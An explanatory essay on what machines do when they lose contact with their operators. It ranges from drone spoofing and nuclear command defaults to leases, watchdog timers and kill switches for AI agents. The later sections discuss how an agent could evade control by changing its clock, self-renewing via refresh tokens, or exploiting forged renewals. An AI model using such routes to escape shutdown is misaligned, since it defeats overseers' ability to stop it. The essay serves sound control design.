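The best-known case involves the RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American surveillance drone that Iran displayed nearly intact in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's command link, which put it on autopilot, and had then sent it false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. Sceptics pointed out that military GPS receivers can use encrypted signals, which an outsider cannot simply forge, although jamming those signals might force a receiver to fall back on unencrypted civilian ones.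 The drone's good condition fits a controlled landing, but Iran covered its underside for the display, so outsiders could not inspect the landing gear.

Public evidence does not settle the dispute, but both sides agree that the American operators lost control before the drone came down. After that, where it went depended on its default behavior and the accuracy of its position data. The default, whatever it was, did not prevent Iran from obtaining the drone. If the engineer's account is right, returning to base was the worst default available, because the attackers could choose which location the drone treated as its base.

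Satellite signals are becoming harder to forge. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo system has offered free authentication of its navigation messages. An attacker can still mislead a receiver by rebroadcasting genuine signals with a delay, because the receiver calculates its position from the time each signal takes to arrive. A drone can also check its satellite position against its own accelerometers and gyroscopes, which no radio signal can alter. Their errors grow with time, so the check is most useful soon after the link goes silent, and a short flight to a nearby landing site relies less on satellites than a long flight home.

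## How do armed forces call off weapons they may be unable to reach?

An army at war has to expect jamming, and if its weapons halt by default when they lose contact, the enemy can disarm them by jamming the link. Armed forces have therefore settled on very different defaults. American nuclear bomber crews turned back if they heard nothing, whereas a British submarine commander who hears nothing for long enough may open a letter that orders a nuclear attack.

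### Bombers that turned back

In the late 1950s the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers, feared that a surprise attack would destroy them on the ground. It wanted to launch them at the first warning, even a doubtful one, without letting a false alarm start a war. Its solution was a procedure first called "fail safe" and later positive control:

1. On a warning, the bombers take off and fly towards their targets.
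2. Each crew has a set turnaround point outside Soviet territory.
3. If an order to go on arrives by radio, more than one member of the crew checks the coded message against sealed documents carried on board. If it is genuine, they continue.
4. A crew that has received no valid order by the turnaround point flies home.

The bombers therefore needed a message to attack but not to turn back. A broken radio, a jammer or a destroyed headquarters had the same effect as a decision to recall them, and, as with a lease, headquarters needed no reply. The arrangement reassured the United States more than the Soviet Union, which complained to the UN Security Council in April 1958 about bombers flying towards its borders, since nobody watching them could be sure that they would turn round.

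Positive control protected against a missed stop order only until the crew accepted an order to attack. After that, a recall order had to reach the crew and pass their checks like any other message. In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, a faulty machine sends the attack code to a group of bombers whose crews have orders to disregard any spoken instruction to come back. Ballistic missiles were a worse problem because they cannot turn round.

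The other weakness was that the Soviet Union could have stopped the bombers by blocking the order to attack. Strategic Air Command spent heavily to prevent this. From 1961 it kept a command post with a general aboard in the air around the clock, and from 1963 it had rockets that could broadcast the order from high above the Earth. President Eisenhower had also authorised some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him.

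Strategic Air Command's communication channels were not all independent. On 24 November 1961, it lost contact simultaneously with the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, and the air defence headquarters in Colorado. An attack seemed the most likely reason for several separate lines to fail together, so bomber crews prepared to take off. The crew of a B-52 flying near Thule then radioed the base and learned that there had been no attack. The lines had all run through one relay station, where a motor had overheated.

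### When silence permits an attack

Britain always has at least one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol. The submarine can receive radio messages while submerged but avoids transmitting, because a transmission could give away its position. The government therefore gets no confirmation that an order has arrived.

Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commanders of all four missile submarines. The letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unread when the prime minister leaves office. Its contents are secret, but the options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, using one's own judgement, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. A commander may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

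Silence transfers the decision whether to fire from the government to a letter whose instructions are fixed. The letter may forbid firing, so silence is not itself an order to fire. If ministers survived but lost every transmitter that could reach the submarine, they could not countermand the letter.

The Soviet Union built a more elaborate system, Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers, above all Valery Yarynich, whose account David Hoffman relied on in *The Dead Hand* (2009). In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on. If officers in a deep bunker then lost contact with the leadership, and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the officers would launch rockets that flew across the country and transmitted launch orders to the surviving missiles. Yarynich said that the designers had considered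 a system that would act with nobody involved but left the final step to the officers, although some Western accounts describe Perimeter as fully automatic. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

Both countries moved away from the bombers' rule to preserve deterrence. If silence always meant standing down, an attacker could escape retaliation by killing a few leaders and cutting the links to their forces. A default that permits retaliation removes the incentive for such an attack. Yarynich also argued that Perimeter made a crisis less dangerous, because a leader who knew that retaliation would follow anyway had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. This second argument fits Perimeter better than deterrence does, because Moscow kept the system secret and a default cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it.

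Both systems risk an attack that nobody alive wants. They reduce that risk by requiring evidence besides silence, such as a radio station going off the air or a detected explosion. As with the lines to Thule, this helps less if one mishap could produce all the signs at once. A nuclear accident near Moscow might have both cut communications and set off the sensors, but the leadership would have had to switch the system on beforehand, and the officers would still have had to act on the signs.

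### What the American directive requires

The main American policy on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

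The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon engaged only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. However, three senior officials could approve a weapon that fell outside this rule, once before formal development and again before it entered use.

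The clause is absent from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | No new targets for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No specific rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep within them | End the engagement or seek an operator's input | The same |
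| What testing and training must provide | Must "ensure" that the weapon behaves as required | Must give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Minimising failure | No definition | Does not mean never engaging targets |

Part of the old rule survives indirectly. A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from senior review only if it has no mode intended for autonomous operation. A drone programmed to start choosing its own targets when the link fails has such a mode, so it would normally need senior approval. But the rule no longer includes a plain design requirement that an engineer could test by cutting the link and watching what the drone did.

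The limits on time and area matter most when the weapon cannot reach an operator. A weapon about to exceed them must either stop or obtain further operator input, so without a link it must stop. This works like a lease, except that the directive sets no maximum time or area. The limits only have to be consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator, so a commander who intends a six-hour search of a whole province could send a weapon that nobody can recall for six hours if the link fails.

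The sentence about never engaging comes from the definition of failure, which lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes. The Department of Defense aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which implies that a false stop also does harm. But the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable, so it doesn't settle how that harm compares with the harm from a missed stop.

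Neither version requires that operators be able to recall every weapon after launch, though operator-supervised weapons must let a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. All the weapons need clear procedures for deactivating their functions, and the 2023 text repeats a departmental principle that people should be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behavior. Neither version explicitly requires deactivation to work despite jamming, but a strict reviewer might infer this from the requirement that weapons work as expected against realistic enemy countermeasures.

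The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, a person can supply that judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and attributed the same position to the directive, but the directive's text supports the Congressional Research Service's reading. A person can therefore satisfy the requirement entirely before launch and have no power to withdraw the decision afterwards.

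CNAS (2023), a defence think tank, pointed out that the rewritten directive kept its central phrase about human judgment unchanged. The US Defense Department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), presented the new version as a clarification. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the changes were not radical, but considered the result an inadequate response to the dangers. The provisions on what a weapon does when it loses contact changed more than the word "clarification" suggests.

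### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It has no rule for a system that nobody can monitor because the link is down. It is more specific about unauthorized stops, requiring the armed forces to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or prevent its use. A supplier's remote off switch would therefore count as a vulnerability, even if the supplier had good reasons for using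 it.

Congress may add its own requirements. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes provisions that a Senate committee approved in the summer of 2026. The Senate's defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, but NOTUS found no detail in it on what that judgment would involve. Michael Horowitz, who led the work on the 2023 version of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But even if a weapon always hits the target its operator chose, the operator may be unable to call it off when a bus pulls up beside the target.

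Another dispute concerns what the directive should count as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that it should cover the software that assigns targets to many drones as well as the drones themselves. This would matter for stop orders too, because calling back one drone achieves little if the software has already sent another to the same target.

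### Weapons that expire without an order

The directive does not apply to mines, which are the oldest weapons that select their victims without an operator present. Most mines have no command link, so states have tried to limit by law how long they stay dangerous.

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines that broke loose and drifted. They went on sinking Chinese fishing boats and coastal vessels after the war had ended, and killed hundreds of people. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines responded with three rules:

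- A mine laid without an anchor must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed.

The second rule resembles a heartbeat. In many anchored mines, the pull of the mooring cable holds a switch in the armed position, so a broken cable disarms the mine unless the switch has rusted. A broken cable is good evidence that something has gone wrong, and the mine can detect it without receiving a message. But compliance with the rule has been poor. Drifting mines remained a hazard long after both world wars, and one damaged a Romanian minesweeper in the Black Sea in September 2022, presumably after breaking loose from a minefield laid in the war in Ukraine.

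On land, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed in 1996, limits how many anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may remain active. At most 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, typically by letting the battery run down. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than one mine in a thousand working after 120 days.

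For a field of 10,000 mines, this allows up to 1,000 live ones after a month and ten after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently, neither has to be especially reliable. The back-up can fail 1% of the time, because 10% × 1% is one in a thousand. The back-up also works differently. Self-destruction requires a working timer and detonator, whereas a mine that needs electricity to explode becomes inactive when its battery runs out, even if everything else in it has broken.

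Expiry has drawbacks. The mines stay dangerous for the whole period, even if peace comes on the second day, and an army that still needs the minefield on day 31 has to lay it again. Many governments decided that limits like these were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines altogether in the Ottawa Convention of 1997.

### Drones that finish an attack after the link fails

Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Most still depend on a continuous link to a pilot. If jamming, terrain or distance breaks the link, the drone falls or drifts off course, so an armed drone may come down somewhere its pilot didn't intend.

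A small attack drone is hardest to control at the end of its flight, when hills and buildings block its signal and it gets closer to any jammer protecting the target. Manufacturers have responded with terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone until the target is visible on the screen and marks it. A small computer on the drone then follows that patch of the image and steers into it, with or without a link. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote *Defining Autonomy*, put the success rate of this method at 70–80%, compared with 10–20% for drones that a pilot flies by hand all the way. These estimates come from a battlefield where each side has reasons to exaggerate, but even a much smaller gain would explain why armies want the technology.

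Whether the pilot can still call off the drone's attack depends on which half of the link has failed. Commands travel up to the drone and video travels back, usually on different frequencies. A jammer near the target mostly affects the drone's receiver, so the pilot may still see the video and notice a civilian walking into view, but be unable to stop the attack. If terrain has blocked only the video, an abort command might get through, but the pilot can no longer see any reason to send one. If both halves work, the pilot can cancel the attack, provided the designer included a way to do so.

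This period is short, since a drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 metres in about 18 seconds. Both the 2012 and current versions of the American directive treat terminal guidance as semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target, so even the deleted clause on lost communications would have allowed it. The greater danger is that the computer loses the marked vehicle in smoke and locks on to a similar one beside it. The drone would then be attacking a target that no operator selected, and there may be no way to stop it.

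Russia's V2U drone goes further. Ukraine's military intelligence service examined captured examples and reported in June 2025 that the drone can search for and choose targets by itself. Tan notes that it can operate where jamming prevents radio control. CSIS considers it the closest anyone has come to a drone that is autonomous from start to finish. The CSIS paper insists that nobody has yet fielded such a drone, but later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Israel's Harpy is a much older example if one accepts a narrow class of targets, since it has hunted for radar transmitters without an operator's help since the 1990s. While such a weapon is searching beyond radio range, only its own programming or a lack of fuel will stop it.

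According to Tan, some weapons that armed forces field as semi-autonomous are technically capable of acting autonomously, and only policy prevents them from doing so. If that restriction is an instruction to the operator, it stops working once the operator loses contact. To work without contact, it has to be in the drone's software, and the next update could still remove it.

### Military need and the ability to recall

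The military case for weapons that need no link is strong. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that they are expected to be valuable where communications are degraded or denied. Requiring continuous control would make them useless there. Even when a link works, its transmissions can reveal the operator's position. CSIS adds that Russia is learning from every engagement, so waiting also has a downside.

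Armies can sometimes counter jamming with a better link instead of giving up the ability to recall a weapon. Since 2024, both sides in Ukraine have flown large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands for ten kilometres or more and is immune to radio jamming. The pilot can therefore call off the attack until the last moment. But the fibre can snag or break, and its weight reduces the drone's range and payload, so it can't replace autonomous terminal guidance everywhere.

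When armed forces cannot reach a weapon, how long it stays out of reach makes a large difference. If there is a one in 10,000 chance each second that something happens to make the operator want to abort, such as a family entering the building, the chance is about 0.2% over the 18 seconds of terminal guidance and about 11% over a 20-minute search. The search also carries a risk that this calculation leaves out, because nobody has looked at the target.

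For this reason, the 2012 clause set roughly the right limit. It let a weapon finish an attack that a person had begun, which preserves most of the benefit that terminal guidance has brought in Ukraine, but barred it from selecting new targets while out of contact unless senior officials approved. Adding the 2023 limits on time and area would cover cases where the chosen target is no longer there. An army that adopted both would lose useful capabilities, mainly the ability to hunt mobile missile launchers far behind enemy lines, where no link reaches and the targets have moved by the time the weapon arrives.

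## How long may a machine go on without renewed permission?

A mine that disarms itself after 30 days stops without an order, as did a bomber that turned back at a set point. A lease applies the same principle to machines that are in touch with their operators most of the time, by stopping them unless their permission is renewed. A lost renewal therefore stops a machine that should have kept running, whereas a lost stop order leaves a machine running when it should have stopped.

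The term "lease" comes from work on file servers. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, defined it as a contract that grants "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". On their network, workstations kept local copies of files from a central server so that they didn't have to contact it every time they used a file. A local copy goes out of date if somebody changes the original. The server can request that each workstation give up its copy before a change, but a workstation that has crashed or lost its connection never replies. The server would then have to wait forever, or make the change and risk leaving someone with the old version.

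In their example, a workstation fetches a program with a ten-second lease. Five seconds later it can run its copy again without contacting the server, but after ten seconds it has to check with the server first. To replace the program, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one doesn't reply, the server can go ahead once that lease expires, because that workstation may no longer use its copy.

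Like the server, an operator who gets no reply from a machine can wait for its permission to expire. For files that every workstation used, Gray and Cheriton had the server regularly broadcast a single renewal covering all those files. To change one file, the server left it out of the next broadcast. An operator with a thousand delivery drones could stop one of them by leaving it out of the renewal broadcast, and a jammer would have no stop order to block.

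### How late the machine can stop

Suppose a lease lasts *L* seconds and the machine's clock runs slow by at most a fraction *ρ*. The machine then takes at most about *L*(1 + *ρ*) seconds of real time to count to *L*. What remains is to decide when it starts counting. If it starts when a renewal arrives, a renewal that spent an hour in a congested network would give it an extra hour. This procedure avoids the problem:

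1. The machine notes the time on its own clock and sends a request containing a new number.
2. If the operator still wants it to continue, the operator's server returns the number with a renewal.
3. The machine counts *L* seconds from the time of its request, and ignores any renewal with an old number.

The operator granted the renewal after the request, so the machine's timer was already running. The machine therefore starts to halt within *L*(1 + *ρ*) seconds after the operator granted the last renewal, however long the reply took.

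Clock error is usually tiny. A clock that runs slow by 100 parts per million adds 0.03 seconds to a five-minute lease and about four minutes to a 30-day one. Gray and Cheriton pointed out that only some clock faults are dangerous. If the holder's clock is slow or the issuer's is fast, the holder may go on using a lease after it has expired by the issuer's clock. The opposite faults make the lease expire early, causing a false stop.

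The time limit fails if the machine can stop or alter the timer. In May 1994 a computer on Clementine, an American spacecraft that had been mapping the Moon, froze while its thrusters were firing. The software limited how long the thrusters could fire, but that limit depended on the frozen computer. The thrusters used up their fuel and left the craft spinning at about 80 revolutions a minute. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, Clementine had a hardware watchdog, a timer on its own circuit that keeps counting down even if the main processor freezes, but the programmers had not had time to use it. An AI agent with full control of a computer could change that computer's clock even when nothing has malfunctioned, so the agent's timer should run on a machine it cannot control.

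### Choosing the length

A short lease limits unwanted action but turns more of the link's ordinary failures into false stops. Suppose a link fails ten times a day and the outage lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute. The chance that an outage lasts longer than *T* minutes is e^(−*T*), so a machine that halts after *T* minutes of silence averages 10e^(−*T*) false stops a day.

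| Limit | False stops per day | About one every | Longest unwanted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.7 | 6.5 hours | 1 minute |
| 2 minutes | 1.4 | 18 hours | 2 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 0.5 | 2 days | 3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 0.07 | 15 days | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 0.0005 | 6 years | 10 minutes |

Raising the limit from one minute to five removes 98% of the false stops but allows up to four more minutes of unwanted action. This assumes the machine renews almost continuously. If it renews only every 30 seconds, an outage of just over half a minute can block two renewals in a row and make a one-minute lease expire.

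Let *F* be the harm from a false stop, *h* the harm from each minute of unwanted action, and *s* the average number of times a day that an operator wants to stop the machine and cannot reach it. The daily harm is at most 10*F*e^(−*T*) + *shT*, which is lowest when the limit *T* is ln(10*F*/*sh*) minutes. If a false stop does 100 units of harm, a minute of unwanted action does 1,000, and an operator wants to stop the machine and cannot reach it once in a hundred days, the best limit is 4.6 minutes. Doubling the harm from a false stop raises the limit only to 5.3 minutes, so rough estimates of the harms are good enough. If unwanted action is a hundred times as harmful as in the first example, the best limit is zero, and the machine should halt as soon as the link drops.

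The shape of the distribution matters more. Real links tend to have many short interruptions and a few very long ones, such as a cut cable. Suppose one outage in a hundred comes from a second group that averages two hours. A ten-minute limit then gives about 0.09 false stops a day instead of 0.0005, and even a one-hour limit gives 0.06. Raising the limit beyond a few minutes mostly adds unwanted action, and the money would be better spent on a second link. A designer should measure how long outages last before choosing a limit, because the average alone is a poor guide to the rare long ones.

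### Factories, cranes and trains

Factories often send safety messages, such as a signal that a hand has broken the beams of a light curtain in front of a press, over the same network as ordinary data. IEC 61784-3, the international standard for such messages, requires designers to allow for a network that loses, delays, repeats, reorders or corrupts them. In PROFIsafe, a system the standard covers, the controller and the device continuously exchange numbered messages. A device that receives no valid new message within its watchdog time switches its outputs to safe values, usually off.

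The numbering is essential because a faulty network component could store a batch of "beams clear" messages and deliver them late. Without numbers, each late message would renew the press's permission to run, even if somebody's hand was inside by then.

A longer watchdog time also means that a light curtain must stand farther from the press it guards. Engineers assume that a hand can approach at two metres a second, so they must add 20 centimetres for each extra 100 milliseconds in the system's worst-case response. But too short a watchdog time halts production whenever the network is busy.

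Radio controls for machines such as cranes follow IEC 62745. If the machine receives no valid signal for a set time, it stops automatically, and it should not restart merely because the signal has returned. This protects an operator whose handset battery is flat, because the crane stops even though the handset's stop button can no longer send a signal.

The European Train Control System makes a time limit on running without contact optional. On lines where trains receive their instructions by radio, a control centre sends each train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a given point. If the driver does not brake in time to stop there, the on-board computer does. A separate contact timer, T_NVCONTACT, sets how long the train may run without a new message from the centre. Each railway chooses whether a train that exceeds this limit makes an emergency stop, brakes normally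 or does nothing. The specification's fallback values are an infinite time and no reaction.

The movement authority makes this safer, because it limits how far the train may go. The signalling system reserves the track ahead for the train, which can normally run to the end of that track without further contact. The timer is for cases where the reserved track becomes unsafe, for instance because a lorry has fallen onto it. With a 40-second timer, a train at 300 km/h would travel 3.3 km before the brakes came on.

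### Time limits on AI agents

Credentials can serve as leases for an AI agent. Many access tokens include an expiry time, which the service receiving the token checks against its own clock, one the agent can't change. Amazon's cloud service, for example, issues temporary credentials that last an hour by default. Zhu and Wang (2026) observe in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that short-lived or heartbeat-renewed credentials limit how long an agent keeps its authority after its controller is lost. But programs often receive a refresh token too, a longer-lasting credential that they can exchange for new short-lived ones. An agent with a refresh token can renew its own lease, so the limit is the life of the refresh token. Expiry also doesn't stop work that another service has already accepted.

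Operators can combine expiry with revocation. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials on command, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Revoking credentials is faster than waiting for them to expire, but they still expire if the command doesn't get through.

A plain limit on run time is simpler still. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for programmers, ends any job after six hours by default. This suits a task that should finish, such as fixing a bug, but the always-on agents in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) take on ongoing responsibilities for their users, so they need permission that somebody can renew.

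OpenAI has built something close to a very short lease for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software that runs the model checks whether a job still has permission each time the job requests output. The software caches recent permissions, which is why a job that has just been stopped can continue for up to 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns.

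The check is well placed, because an agent cannot choose its next action without output from the model. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. It could check with Control Room on every request, but this would increase traffic and halt the research whenever Control Room had a brief fault. In Gray and Cheriton's system, a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to a tenth of what it would be with a check every time. OpenAI could instead send cancellations directly to the caches and keep the 35-second expiry in case a cancellation gets lost.

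OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, also sets a time limit. An agent must work within a scope that the user understands and accepts. "Every scope must include a shutdown timer", after which the agent stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. Any sub-agents work under the same scope. In one example, an agent about to book a business trip proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit. Like a train's movement authority, the budget limits how far the agent can go even if the clock fails. The rule has the highest level of authority in the document, so neither users nor developers can override it.

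By itself, such a timer depends on the model obeying it and knowing the time, which a model usually learns only from text that the harness supplies. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its models did not yet fully follow it. The document recommended recording the scope in a structured form, with a latest time and a maximum cost, partly so that the platform could enforce it. If the harness reads the latest time and ends the run itself, stopping does not depend on the agent's obedience.

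OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). It is unconfirmed whether the new text keeps the shutdown timer. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and welcomed a new section instructing models to support attempts to correct them or shut them down. That section would not replace the timer, because a model can support a shutdown only if it learns that somebody wants one.

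The most ambitious proposal puts the lease in the hardware. According to Axios, the think tank CNAS proposed AI chips in 2024 that work only with a valid operating licence. Versions of the technology exist, but CNAS thinks they would need hardening against sophisticated attacks, and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every advanced chip. An agent would find this timer harder to escape than one in its harness, because it needs a chip to run on.

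When a chip's licence expires, though, every program on the chip stops. This may also be a slow way to stop an agent. If licences last 30 days and each chip renews only on the last day, somebody who decides to stop a chip at a random moment waits 15 days on average. Hourly licences would cut the average wait to half an hour, but every data centre would have to reach the issuer every hour to keep running. Long licences could still be useful for withdrawing computing power from a company that has broken the rules, but they would have expired too late to help Summer Yue.

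### Blocked renewals

A jammer can halt a machine by blocking its renewals, but a longer lease makes this harder. If the lease is five minutes, the jammer has to keep the link down for about five minutes, which gives the operator time to notice and switch to another link.

Leases can also have different lengths for different powers. Gray and Cheriton suggested that a server set the lease length separately for each file and each workstation. An AI agent could have a one-minute lease for making payments and a one-day lease for reading files. A short outage would stop the payments, where a mistake is expensive, but the agent could still read files.

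The issuer can fail even when nobody attacks it. In the 1989 design it was one file server, and emptysqua.re's *Leases*, a review of the paper, notes that this made it a single point of failure. In November 2026 a fault prevented OpenAI's users from starting new runs of its Workspace Agents for 9 hours and 42 minutes, according to APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 11, 2026* (2026). If an issuer of five-minute leases were down for that long, every machine that depended on it would halt, and many would request renewal simultaneously when it came back.

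Several issuers can share the job of renewing a lease. If any one of three can renew it, renewals continue even when two are down, but an operator who wants to stop the machine has to get all three to refuse. Requiring two of the three is a reasonable compromise. If each is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, renewals are unavailable only about 0.03% of the time, and an attacker who takes over one issuer can't use it alone to keep the machine running or to halt it.

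### Renewals that mean nothing

On 31 January 2003 a commuter train derailed at Waterfall, south of Sydney, killing the driver and six passengers. The driver had probably had a heart attack. The train had a dead man's pedal, which should have applied the brakes when he stopped holding it in position, but the inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had kept it there. Vigilance devices address this weakness by requiring the driver to act at intervals, for example by cancelling a warning light.

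Programmers sometimes let an automatic routine reset a watchdog timer, and the routine may keep doing so after the main program has frozen. Similarly, a drone's ground station usually sends its heartbeat whether or not anyone is sitting at it. The heartbeat is useful for showing that the link and the program work, but it is no evidence that a person still wants the machine to continue.

Asking a person to approve every renewal soon becomes impractical. Someone who supervises 100 agents on five-minute leases would have to approve 1,200 renewals an hour, or one every three seconds. OpenAI warned in 2025 that too many requests for confirmation could lead users to approve everything automatically. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" in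 its list of concerning failures.

I would require the agent to hold two current leases to keep running. Software would renew a short one every minute or so, provided that the monitoring was working and had raised no alarm. This would limit how long the agent ran after a technical failure. A person would renew a longer one, perhaps once a day, after looking at what the agent had done, to limit how long it ran with nobody paying attention.

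Alarms also need a default for when nobody responds. Axios reports that when OpenAI's monitoring flags an agent, staff are supposed to pause it unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the agent to continue. But if a person has to carry out the pause and staff do not respond, the agent keeps running. Having the agent's lease expire after those 30 minutes would stop it without anyone having to act. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

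Leases also give an attacker a reason to forge renewals as well as stop orders, because a forged renewal can keep a machine running after its operator has tried to stop it. The numbers on factory messages do not prevent this, since they protect against accidents and an attacker can work out the next number. A machine on a lease therefore has to authenticate its renewals at least as carefully as its stop orders, which an attacker could forge to halt a machine that should be running.

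## How does a machine know that a stop order is genuine?

### Stop orders that anyone could send

Polish trains brake when they receive an emergency radio signal called radio-stop. On the night of 25 August 2023, somebody broadcast it without authorisation in the north-western region of West Pomerania, delaying more than 20 trains. The Russian anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin also played over railway radios that weekend, according to Notes from Poland (2023). On the Sunday, three more signals halted trains in the north-east, and police arrested two men, one of them a police officer.

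A spokesman for the security services said that Russian operations might be behind incidents in which forged radio signals stopped Polish trains, while the Polish security site Niebezpiecznik thought they were pranks. Either was possible, because the railway neither encrypted the stop signal nor checked who had sent it, and the instructions for producing it were public. *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (Schneier, 2023) quotes an estimate by the researcher Lukasz Olejnik that $30 of radio equipment was enough.

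An open signal does have the advantage that bystanders can use it. One of Schneier's readers brought up *The Railway Children*, in which children wave red cloth to stop a train before it hits a landslide. The driver is right to stop even though the children have no authority over the railway, and any check on the sender would exclude people like them.

Poland is replacing its old railway radio with GSM-R, a digital mobile phone network for railways that protects calls against eavesdropping and interference. PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe (2024), which manages the tracks, blamed the project's delays on the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and its contractors. The company's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) announced full operation on about 1,500 km of line from March 2026 and said that the new system greatly reduces the risk of unauthorised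 alarms. That is less than a tenth of the network, so the old signal presumably still works on most lines. Telecompaper's *Polish railway carrier PKP PLK gets 9 bids for contract* reported that in July 2026 the company received nine bids for a 735 million złoty contract to extend the system and finish work already begun.

American freight trains have a similar weakness. A device on the last wagon reports brake-line pressure to the locomotive by radio, and it can apply the brakes from the rear when the locomotive sends a command. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, disclosed that an attacker could also send such commands (CVE-2025-1727). CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) warned that forged commands could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. As of that September, CISA had received no reports of an attack.

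The railroads had known about the flaw for a long time. Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credited, found it in 2012 and later learned that somebody had reported it to the Association of American Railroads in 2005. According to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* (2025), Smith said the association wanted proof from a real railway instead of a laboratory, which was hard to provide safely. The other researcher, Eric Reuter, found the flaw independently in 2018 and presented it at a hacking conference.

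Smith says equipment costing less than $500 could control a train's brakes from far away and that an attacker could shut down the whole national network. CISA's Chris Butera replied that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol. Butera's argument is stronger against a nationwide shutdown, which would need transmitters in many places, than against an attack on one train.

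The association chose a replacement radio protocol in April 2025. Ondas, which sells radios for it, estimated that the railroads would have to upgrade about 25,000 locomotives and 45,000 end-of-train devices, and hoped to start in 2026 (Ondas, 2025). By March 2026, the company expected complete specifications by the end of the year and products in 2027 (Ondas, 2026). Siemens, which makes some of the existing devices, plans no software fix for them. The weakness will therefore last at least 22 years from the first report.

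### Checking who sent an order

The end-of-train devices check each message only with a checksum, a number calculated from the message to detect accidental errors. Anyone who knows the method can calculate the right checksum for a forged message.

A message authentication code relies on a secret key that the operator and the machine share. The operator calculates a short code from the order and the key, and sends it with the order. The machine repeats the calculation and accepts the order only if the two codes match. If the method is sound, an attacker without the key can do no better than guess, and each guess at a code of *n* bits (ones and zeros) has a 1 in 2^*n* chance of being right.

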